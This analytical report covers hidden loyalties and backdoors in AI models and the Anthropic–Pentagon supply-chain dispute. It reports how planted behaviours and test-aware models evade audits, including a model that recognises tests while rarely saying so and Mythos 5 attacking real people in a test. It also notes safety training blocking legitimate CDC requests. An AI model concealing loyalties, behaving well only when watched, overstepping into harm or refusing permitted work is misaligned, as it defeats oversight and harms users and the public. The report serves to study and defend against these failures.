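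The agent often had good evidence and failed to use it. It never tried the simpler version of the text-completion tool in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it. A tool meant to make models more honest cut the agent's success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models admitted to faults they did not have. A supplier could reasonably object to receiving ten accusations of which at most one was true. The scores also do not show how often the agent would accuse a clean model, because every model in AuditBench has something to find.

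In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the weights differently. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model and trained a small add-on that made each copy describe its own behaviour. They then attached the add-on to models with behaviours that were not in its training. With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best earlier tool that examined a model's internals. The lead over questioning may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues later corrected an error in some of their models, repeated their experiments, and got 58% with their best questioning tool.

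The add-on can reveal what a hidden trigger does without the auditor finding the trigger. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on nine models that obeyed harmful requests written in a secret code but behaved normally when addressed in plain language. It detected the missing safeguards in seven of them at least once, although it never mentioned the code. It did less well on a copy of the model from the 2025 contest, where it described 16 of 52 planted habits but never the aim behind them. An auditor might likewise learn that a model with a planted loyalty treats certain people oddly without learning whom this helps.

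The method also works best if the auditor starts with a clean model. When Shenoy and colleagues planted a behaviour after preparing the add-on, the model described it in 22 to 26% of answers, compared with 8 to 10% when the behaviour was already in the starting model. A ministry that suspects its supplier may not have a version it can trust to be clean.

Newer methods have brought modest improvements. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) blended the weights of models with known behaviours to create extra training examples for such an add-on. The add-on then described hidden behaviours in AuditBench 4.7 percentage points more often. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used eight models with hidden goals to test detectors that read a model's internal activity for signs of lying. At a setting that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, a typical detector caught about 40% of the lies. A score based on the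 model's own reply when asked whether it had been truthful caught 39%, so access to the internals added almost nothing in this test.

### How real loyalties might differ

The researchers planted all these behaviours themselves, mostly through brief extra training on a finished open model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training can leave unusually clear traces in a model's internal activity. A loyalty that entered during the main training might be more diffuse, so these experiments may overstate how well white-box audits, which examine a model's internals, would detect it.

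The experiments also lack a plotter who keeps adjusting the model until the auditors fail. AuditBench gives some idea of how much this could matter, because it used different methods to plant and conceal the same behaviours in different groups of models. Averaged over all its tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time against the easiest group and 22.2% against the hardest.

The small size of Lamerton and Roger's models could bias their results in either direction. A larger model might understand its beneficiary's interests well enough to help in unexpected ways, which would give auditors more chances to notice the loyalty, but it might also hide the loyalty better. Nobody has tested whether auditors can find an adaptive loyalty in a leading model, and low detection rates for a narrow loyalty in a 7B model are poor evidence of whether they could.

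### Models that suspect a test

Leading models, unlike the small ones, often consider whether someone is testing them, which matters to auditors. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

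A disloyal model could use such a suspicion to decide when to behave. Lamerton and Roger built a crude version of this into their loyalty, whose activation condition included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's test. Suppose that a more capable model acts on its loyalty in 70% of suitable conversations, but never when it believes it is being tested. If it recognised 96% of tests, the loyalty would appear in only 2.8% of suitable ones. The chance that it stayed hidden through 30 of them would be

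0.972³⁰ ≈ 43%

Without test awareness, the chance would be practically zero. This illustration is pessimistic because a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or behave the same either way.

Auditors cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that in AISI's tests of an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model tested earlier. A model that worked out its beneficiary's wishes in this way would leave no visible trace of the kind Grok's searches left.

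It is less clear how much test awareness changes what models do. Anthropic's investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimated whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, outsiders cannot tell how much to discount a good result.

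A bad result needs less discounting than a clean one. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unrelated to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. Auditors should therefore take it seriously if a model favours one politician in a test, but finding no favouritism across many tests is weaker evidence than it appears.

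A government can make its tests harder to recognise by replaying real requests from its own offices, with their files and tools, to a separate copy of the model. It could then change the names to create matched controls. But putting one general's name in another's career may create contradictions that reveal the test. The auditors would also have to change dates, units and past postings, and check that the altered request still made sense to someone who knew the subject.

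## Anthropic and the Pentagon: the courts consider whether a supplier can be trusted

Audits can miss a planted loyalty, so a government may have to decide without a conclusive test whether to trust a supplier. US procurement law lets officials exclude a supplier if they think someone might sabotage or manipulate its products, without having to show that anyone has. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, used two such laws against Anthropic after the company openly refused to permit two uses of its Claude models. A federal judge in California struck down one of the decisions in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

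### From a contract term to a ban

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon got Claude Gov, a set of versions built for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes a relationship that had gone well. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

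The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

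On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

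The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He also declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

The formal justification came afterwards. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, completed a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice of the decision by email on 4 March but did not see the determination itself until after it had sued. On the morning of 4 March, Michael also wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here."

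### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Hegseth had made two designations under different laws. Congress passed the first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010, because it worried that foreign-made components could leave military systems open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and is available to civilian agencies too. The main differences are:

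| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| Warning the supplier first | The statute does not require it | Normally required, with a chance to respond, but officials can delay it in an urgent case |
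| Where Anthropic challenged it | Federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March. As Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, a supplier excluded under the 2018 law can go directly to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

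Neither definition plainly says whether the person must intend harm. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" imply bad intent, as does "adversary" in the older law. But a supplier that openly retrains a model to refuse certain military requests could be said to "manipulate" how the model functions, even if the supplier means well. This makes the 2018 law easier to apply to suppliers that intend no harm. However, "manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts, and courts often interpret the last, general word in such a list in light of the others. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accordingly described the law as aimed at intentional sabotage by hostile actors.

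### What Anthropic could do to a model already in use

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. He described Claude as a black box controlled by a hostile party and said it might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". But he did not explain how Anthropic would do any of this.

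Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it has no access to the model after handing it over to the Pentagon or a contractor. It cannot see what users ask, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the scoring tool cannot block anything. A deployed model does not change by itself, and replacing it means training a new one that the Pentagon must approve. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the two disputed restrictions and no direct view of how the military used Claude.

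The government retreated quickly. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The government eventually wrote that real-time access was not its "true concern". It also conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of any other opaque AI model.

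The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic could secretly train its moral and political judgments into each new version of a model before delivering it, and that the Pentagon might not notice. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it, so a possible problem with a future model did not justify acting without warning in March.

The government's second argument was much better than its first. A model with a hidden loyalty does not need a connection to its maker, because the loyalty is in the weights. It would behave the same way on a sealed military network, and an ordinary-looking document could carry the phrase that activates it. Anthropic's proof that it could not reach a deployed model therefore answered the argument about a kill switch but did not address hidden loyalties.

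The concession about other models also does not make officials' distrust of a supplier irrelevant, provided that they have a good reason for it. If every leading model is equally opaque, officials cannot choose between them by inspecting them and have to rely more on what they know about the companies.

### No one tested Claude for a loyalty

Before the Pentagon installs a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that the tests would miss a weakness Anthropic had planted.

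Legally, this counted heavily against the government, which had made an accusation and not answered the evidence against it. But the tests are weak protection, because a narrow loyalty would rarely show up in responses to typical requests. The government could have used research such as Lamerton and Roger's to argue that its own tests were inadequate, but that argument would have applied to every supplier, including those that had accepted its terms.

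The record contains little else. Michael mentioned an audit of Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government did not claim that it had found anything. Lin found that a vendor's preliminary report on the company, dated 26 February, did not support the alleged risks. Her account of the evidence includes no test of whether Claude favoured Anthropic or anyone else.

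The closest thing to obstruction came in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, and there is no sign that the agency suspected malice. The incident does support the more modest complaint that a supplier's safety training can unintentionally get in the way of legitimate government work.

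### The California judgment

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that the designation under the 2010 law was unlawful and arbitrary, because that law concerns "covert acts or hacks", not open positions about contract terms. The Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier, but it could not treat Anthropic as a likely saboteur without a concrete reason to expect sabotage.

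The Pentagon had also skipped required internal checks. The law required Hegseth to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to the committees contained no such discussion. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, who had less at stake in the negotiations with Anthropic. Michael wrote it instead, although he ran a different office and was negotiating with the company at the time.

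Lin concluded that national security was a pretext. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, and Michael was still trying to reach a deal after calling the company an unacceptable threat. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

In a court filing, the government said its concern about secret changes to the model applied whatever the contract allowed. Lin inferred that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation simply by accepting the terms on 27 February. The filing undermines a reply the government could have made, that officials may consider a supplier risky and still want its product if a better contract would reduce the risk. If the government believed that signing would not remove the danger, it is hard to see why Hegseth had offered to drop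 the matter if Anthropic signed.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal from the government was expected. The government had already appealed a temporary order that Lin issued in March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been more receptive to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war. The law firm Jones Walker reports that they also called the questions novel and difficult. They asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models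 before or after delivering them, a question that covered both the updates and the kill switch.

At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas was willing to set aside the kill switch and the harsh language about Anthropic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying the Pentagon would still be concerned because "the model is unpredictable". Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might well announce new red lines.

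Unpredictability is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, since all such models are unpredictable. Swingle's point about new red lines was at least about the company, but a supplier announces its red lines, so the Pentagon would presumably have heard about a new one.

On 25 September Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk the law covers. The majority treated balancing the risks from a new technology as Hegseth's responsibility, and found that he had not exceeded his powers under the law or the Constitution.

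Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. (Clearinghouse's summary says she thought it did, but the summary appears to omit a "not", since that view would have put her with the majority.) She had already sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing. Her view on the definition was close to Lin's, although the two judges were applying different statutes.

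The two courts also disagreed about whether the government should have warned Anthropic first. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision, made nine days before hers, about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The court held that the government should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the matter was urgent enough for Hegseth to act immediately, although he had allowed the military to keep using Claude for up to six months.

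The California judgment removed the government-wide ban and the order to contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's ruling left the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its own systems and from what contractors supply for them.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

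### Why the Pentagon might need this power

One can argue for excluding Anthropic without believing that it would commit sabotage. Commanders who plan an operation around a model need to know that both it and its replacement will do what they expect, and a company with strong views about war would be training the replacement. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business.

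As an example of what such control could mean, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. In an emergency, that requirement would give a private company something like the second key needed for a missile launch. Its executives are unelected and might not answer the phone. The analogy is imperfect, because withholding a real second key prevents a launch, while Anthropic could only have complained about a breach of contract. But officers who respect contracts would still have had to wait for an answer.

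There is also a good argument for letting officials act before they have proof. If a judge wrongly forces the military to keep a dangerous product, people may die, which is worse than a supplier losing money on a contract it should have kept. Proof can also come too late. Crypto AG's customers would have waited decades for it, and Britain ordered Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks without it. The government told the D.C. Circuit that judges should defer most to predictions about security, according to Law & Crime.

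These arguments are strong reasons to let the Pentagon stop buying Claude, and Anthropic never disputed that it could. They are weaker reasons to label the company a threat or to order contractors to cut unrelated ties with it, and the government did not defend that order in court. The best argument for using a special power was that ordinary purchasing decisions might leave Claude inside products that other contractors supply. Lin answered that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that ordinary rules already restrict some subcontractors. But the rule she cited covers companies that the government has suspended, barred or proposed to bar, and Anthropic was not one of them. The Pentagon may therefore need some way to exclude a subcontractor's product without accusing its maker of sabotage.

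### When criticism counts as a security risk

Relying on trust is dangerous because an official can withdraw it from anyone who causes trouble. In his account of how Anthropic became a threat, Michael first called the disagreement "potentially manageable", then listed what had made it worse: the company's insistence on its terms, the approval role he said it wanted, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and its questions about how the military had used Claude. At least one of these was public criticism, and none was an attempt to tamper with a model.

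The questions centered on a remark by an Anthropic executive, who had asked a software company about the use of Claude in an operation. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or objected to the operation. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

When Lin's court asked whether the government could cancel a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with worries about the government's actions, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the D.C. Circuit's ruling had widened what can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain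 of where they stand. CCIA represents technology companies, so it has an interest in narrow rules.

Anthropic's request for a rehearing makes the same objection more forcefully. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. This is the losing party's description of the ruling, and the law still requires a written determination that a court can review. But if a model's opacity and an official's distrust are together enough to justify the label, review will rarely change the outcome, because every leading model is opaque and only the official can say whether he trusts its maker.

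A defence secretary could also use this power to make the military's AI more loyal to himself or the president, by excluding suppliers that insist on limits and keeping those that do what he asks. Hegseth promised to replace Claude with a "more patriotic service". He may have meant only a supplier that accepted the Pentagon's terms, but the law gives outsiders little means of checking whether he wanted AI that was more loyal to him or the president.

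### Would a saboteur have refused?

One argument in Anthropic's favour is that a company planning sabotage would have signed the contract without objecting, because it would want its model on as many classified systems as possible. A public quarrel with the Pentagon makes that less likely.

A calculation shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that one AI supplier in 100 would plant a hidden loyalty. Suppose also that 20% of honest suppliers would openly refuse the Pentagon's terms, but only 5% of disloyal ones, because the rest would rather keep the contract. The chance that a supplier that refuses is disloyal is then

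(0.01 × 0.05) ÷ (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.20) ≈ 0.25%

Refusing lowers the estimated chance that a supplier is untrustworthy from 1% to about 0.25%, while accepting quietly raises it to about 1.2%.

These figures are invented, and the result depends on what kind of saboteur the government fears. The argument works well for a spy, or for an executive who plans to seize power. It works less well for people who openly oppose a particular use of their technology and consider tampering only after they fail to stop it, which is closer to what the government said it feared. If 60% of such people would have refused openly first, a refusal raises the chance of disloyalty from 1% to about 3%.

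An open refusal could therefore justify a closer look at a supplier's next model. But even under the assumption that favours the government, about 97% of the suppliers that refuse would be honest. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had moved from arguing to tampering. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude, which a company that wanted to sabotage the military's systems would have had little reason to do.

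The calculation also shows a gap in the Pentagon's scrutiny. A supplier could have accepted the Pentagon's terms in order to get a disloyal model inside, but no supplier came under suspicion for accepting them.

### An open limit is not a hidden loyalty

Anthropic's two restrictions lacked the main features of a hidden loyalty. The company disclosed them, argued for them in emails and told the press about them. They limited what the Pentagon could do but did not make Claude work secretly for Anthropic or anyone else.

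Lin treated this difference as decisive because she read the 2010 law as being about what a supplier might do secretly. The D.C. Circuit's majority let the Pentagon use an open disagreement as part of its case that there was a risk inside the model. That is somewhat reasonable, since a company's public views may indicate how it will train its next model. But the Pentagon still needed evidence about the model, and it produced none.

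Neither approach would be much use against a well-hidden loyalty. Lin requires some concrete reason to suspect sabotage, which a careful conspirator would avoid giving. The D.C. Circuit lets officials act on much less, but they still have to decide whom to distrust, and a conspirator would try to seem agreeable. Both laws let officials remove a supplier they suspect, but officials would have to find grounds for suspicion elsewhere, for example by examining how a company trained its model. Lin's account of the dispute mentions no Pentagon request to do that.

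The ban may even have made hidden limits more likely. Anthropic put its objections in a contract, where the Pentagon could see them, and Hegseth tried to cut it off from every military contractor. Another company with the same objections could sign the "all lawful uses" clause and secretly train its model to perform badly on the uses it objects to. The Pentagon said it feared this kind of tampering, but it would have no reason to distrust that company.

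## Several AI suppliers instead of one: the Pentagon's 2026 contracts

Before its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon relied on a single company's AI models for its classified work. It has since signed agreements with eight companies. This looks a little like counterbalancing, in which a ruler who cannot be sure of one army keeps another, though the Pentagon had other reasons for wanting several suppliers. A second model protects a state from a disloyal one only under certain conditions.

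### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX would put their AI on its classified networks. Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, for information classified as secret, and at Impact Level 7, for the Pentagon's most sensitive material. Some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not give start dates or prices.

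The eight companies may give the Pentagon about five separate sources of models, and only three of those sources have models in wide military use. Google and OpenAI make leading models, as does SpaceX, which merged with xAI earlier in the year. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that Nvidia, best known for chips, has also released open models, but that it is unclear which products the agreements cover. Reflection is a newer start-up that Nvidia backs. Emil Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and Oracle also runs a cloud service.

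The companies agreed to "lawful operational use", a broad term of the kind Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites press reports that Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly says that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but Google has no right to veto a lawful government decision. OpenAI says its contract rules out using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. These limits sound much like the two Anthropic wanted.

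According to the War Department's announcement, the purpose of having so many suppliers is to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on a company that is hard to replace. Michael said that day that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Soon afterwards he promised that the department would never again be "single-threaded with any one model", as Government Executive's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* reports. By September he was also worried about being stuck with a model that had fallen behind its competitors. He was guarding against suppliers that openly refuse or fall behind, and did not mention a model that secretly serves someone else.

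The Pentagon also avoided relying on single suppliers from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it required that at least two factories be able to make each critical electronic component (prue, 2025, *AI in Government*). This kept parts coming if one factory failed, but it would have done little about a sabotaged design, because both factories would have built the same design.

### Who uses which model

On GenAI.mil, staff can choose among three companies' models. The military version of ChatGPT is meant for document-heavy planning, policy, logistics and administrative work, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Michael told reporters that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either.

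Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive quoted by Government Executive, told Nextgov/FCW that he expects the military to use different models for writing code, analysing data, managing supplies and targeting. If he is right, each model will mostly work alone, so an honest model that orders spare parts will do nothing to stop a disloyal one that handles targeting.

Staff can compare models themselves. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomed this in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). She thought comparing answers would teach people that the systems differ. Such comparisons could occasionally expose a disloyal model, but an officer with a deadline is unlikely to ask three models the same question, and would probably blame any odd answer on ordinary unreliability.

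A more formal check may exist out of public view. Neither the official announcement nor Michael's explanations of it mention one model checking another. But The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026 has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

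### Is this counterbalancing?

In De Bruin's account of counterbalancing, coups fail largely because members of the rival force fight back, expecting to lose their positions if the plotters win. They also have weapons and a commander outside the army who can order them to resist. The Pentagon's AI models have no equivalent of either.

Suppliers have reasons to expose a hidden loyalty in a rival's model. Google, for example, would gain business if the Pentagon dropped ChatGPT, and it would have much to fear from a government controlled by the head of a rival company. But a company can't expose a rival's model if it never sees the model's output, and Anthropic could not see how the military used even its own model. The 2025 contracts have each company forecast the risks of its own products. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. A competitor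 would look harder for faults, though it would also have a reason to exaggerate them.

OpenAI seems to have kept more access than Anthropic had. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs its own safety software and updates the classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses. This arrangement might catch an official who crosses OpenAI's limits, but it cannot protect the Pentagon from OpenAI, because OpenAI controls both the model and the software that monitors it. The arrangement also gives OpenAI continuing influence over a deployed system, which the Pentagon had wrongly accused Anthropic of having.

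The models have no careers or privileges to protect, but a developer could train one to report signs of disloyalty in another model's work, which might substitute for that motive. For this to prevent a betrayal, the Pentagon would still have to show the model the other's work, give it someone to report to, and let its objection delay an action until a person had looked into it.

Refusing a request is currently the closest a model comes to resisting, and the Pentagon has tried to make refusals rarer. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The request may have been innocent,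 since ordinary safety training sometimes blocks legitimate government work. But a model that rarely refuses will also do little to stop an official who gives it an illegal order.

All the suppliers also work for the same department. The parallel militaries that Quinlivan studied stood outside the defence ministry's chain of command, so an army commander could not order them to stand aside. A defence secretary, by contrast, can change the instructions of every model the Pentagon uses, or stop using any that don't comply. Having several suppliers makes this easier because, according to Fudan University's analysis, no single company can enforce its own limits once the military can turn to another. Being able to switch protects the government from a supplier that wants to dictate policy, but it also removes an obstacle for an official who wants to misuse the models.

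### The odds with eight suppliers

Suppose that each of eight suppliers has a 5% chance of delivering a model with a hidden loyalty. (All the figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.) If the suppliers are independent of one another, the chance that at least one model is compromised is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

With one supplier the chance would be 5%, so the Pentagon is much more likely to have a disloyal model somewhere if it buys from eight. But each disloyal model would then do only about an eighth of the work, so the average share of work going to disloyal models is 5% either way. With eight suppliers, it is also much less likely that disloyal models do all the work.

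There are 56 ways to pick five suppliers out of eight, so the chance that exactly five are compromised is

56 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95³ ≈ 0.000015

Adding the chances for six, seven and eight hardly changes the result. A disloyal majority has a probability of about 1 in 65,000.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that some shared cause compromises all eight at once. The chance of a disloyal majority is then at least 1%, roughly 650 times higher than before, and no number of additional suppliers exposed to the same cause can bring it below that. The effect depends on how the Pentagon uses the models:

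| How the Pentagon uses the models | What defeats the arrangement | Independent suppliers | With a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier does everything | That supplier is compromised | 5% | 6% |
| Eight suppliers divide the work, and one disloyal model can do serious harm | At least one is compromised | 34% | 34% |
| Two suppliers' models do the same task, and staff examine the differences | Both are compromised | 0.25% | 1.2% |
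| Eight models vote | Five or more are compromised | 0.0015% | 1.0% |

The second row fits what officials have described so far, because a model needs only access, not a majority, to leak secrets or sabotage code. The two lower rows show how much safer the Pentagon could be if it used the models to check one another. They also show that most of the remaining risk would come from the shared cause.

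Eight is also a high estimate of the number of separate models. If only three are separate, two make a majority, and the probability of a disloyal majority rises from 1 in 65,000 to about 1 in 140, even without a shared cause of disloyalty.

### What could compromise several suppliers at once

Leading developers train their models on overlapping internet text and use similar methods, so prue warns that the same flaw could appear in products that look independent. An attacker who planted a few hundred documents on the public web might give several developers' models the same simple backdoor or political slant.

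Developers also train models on answers from other models. When Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained a small Llama model on answers from DeepSeek, it picked up some of DeepSeek's slant on Chinese subjects. A loyalty that affected a model's answers only in rare circumstances might not spread this way, since few of the training answers would reflect it, but nobody has shown that it can't.

Models from different suppliers can also be compromised together through the software and equipment around them. Project Maven began in 2017 with Google as an early partner. Google left the next year after its employees protested, and Palantir has been the main contractor since, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The military has changed the models on Maven, but they still work through Palantir's platform. Someone who controlled such a platform could add the same hidden instruction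 to every model, withhold a document from all of them, or change their answers before a commander saw them. There is no evidence that anyone has done this to Maven. Outsiders can't easily tell who in the government would be responsible for preventing it, because in November 2026 the Pentagon declined to tell Vincent who was running the programme.

Most leading models also depend on Nvidia's chips. A fault in the chips could disable several models at once, but it would be a poor way to make them loyal to anyone.

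Government pressure is the shared cause that would need the least technical skill. An official who wanted the military's models to favour him could ask each company to make the same quiet change while tuning its government version, and describe it as a security requirement. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) argues that the American AI industry and the US military are becoming a single system. That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic has just spent months fighting the Pentagon in court, but the other suppliers saw from that fight how much a company can lose by refusing.

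Using several suppliers makes such a plot harder to keep secret, because the official would have to involve people at each company, and any of them could talk. Quinlivan similarly argues that officers who face a parallel military must bring more units into a coup and so risk exposure. Competition between suppliers also protects well against a loyalty to one company's chief executive, the case that worries Davidson and colleagues most, because rival companies have no reason to build that loyalty into their own models.

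### Making the models check one another

prue proposes that governments base critical decisions on the combined answers of several different models. In the simplest version, two suppliers' models would get the same files and the same question, and a person would examine any important difference between their answers.

Comparing models from different suppliers during real work would avoid one of the main weaknesses of audits, which is that auditors have to guess what activates a hidden loyalty. The comparison would already be running when the activation condition occurs. If a phrase in a document causes one model to leave a general's name out of a report, a model from another supplier will probably still include it.

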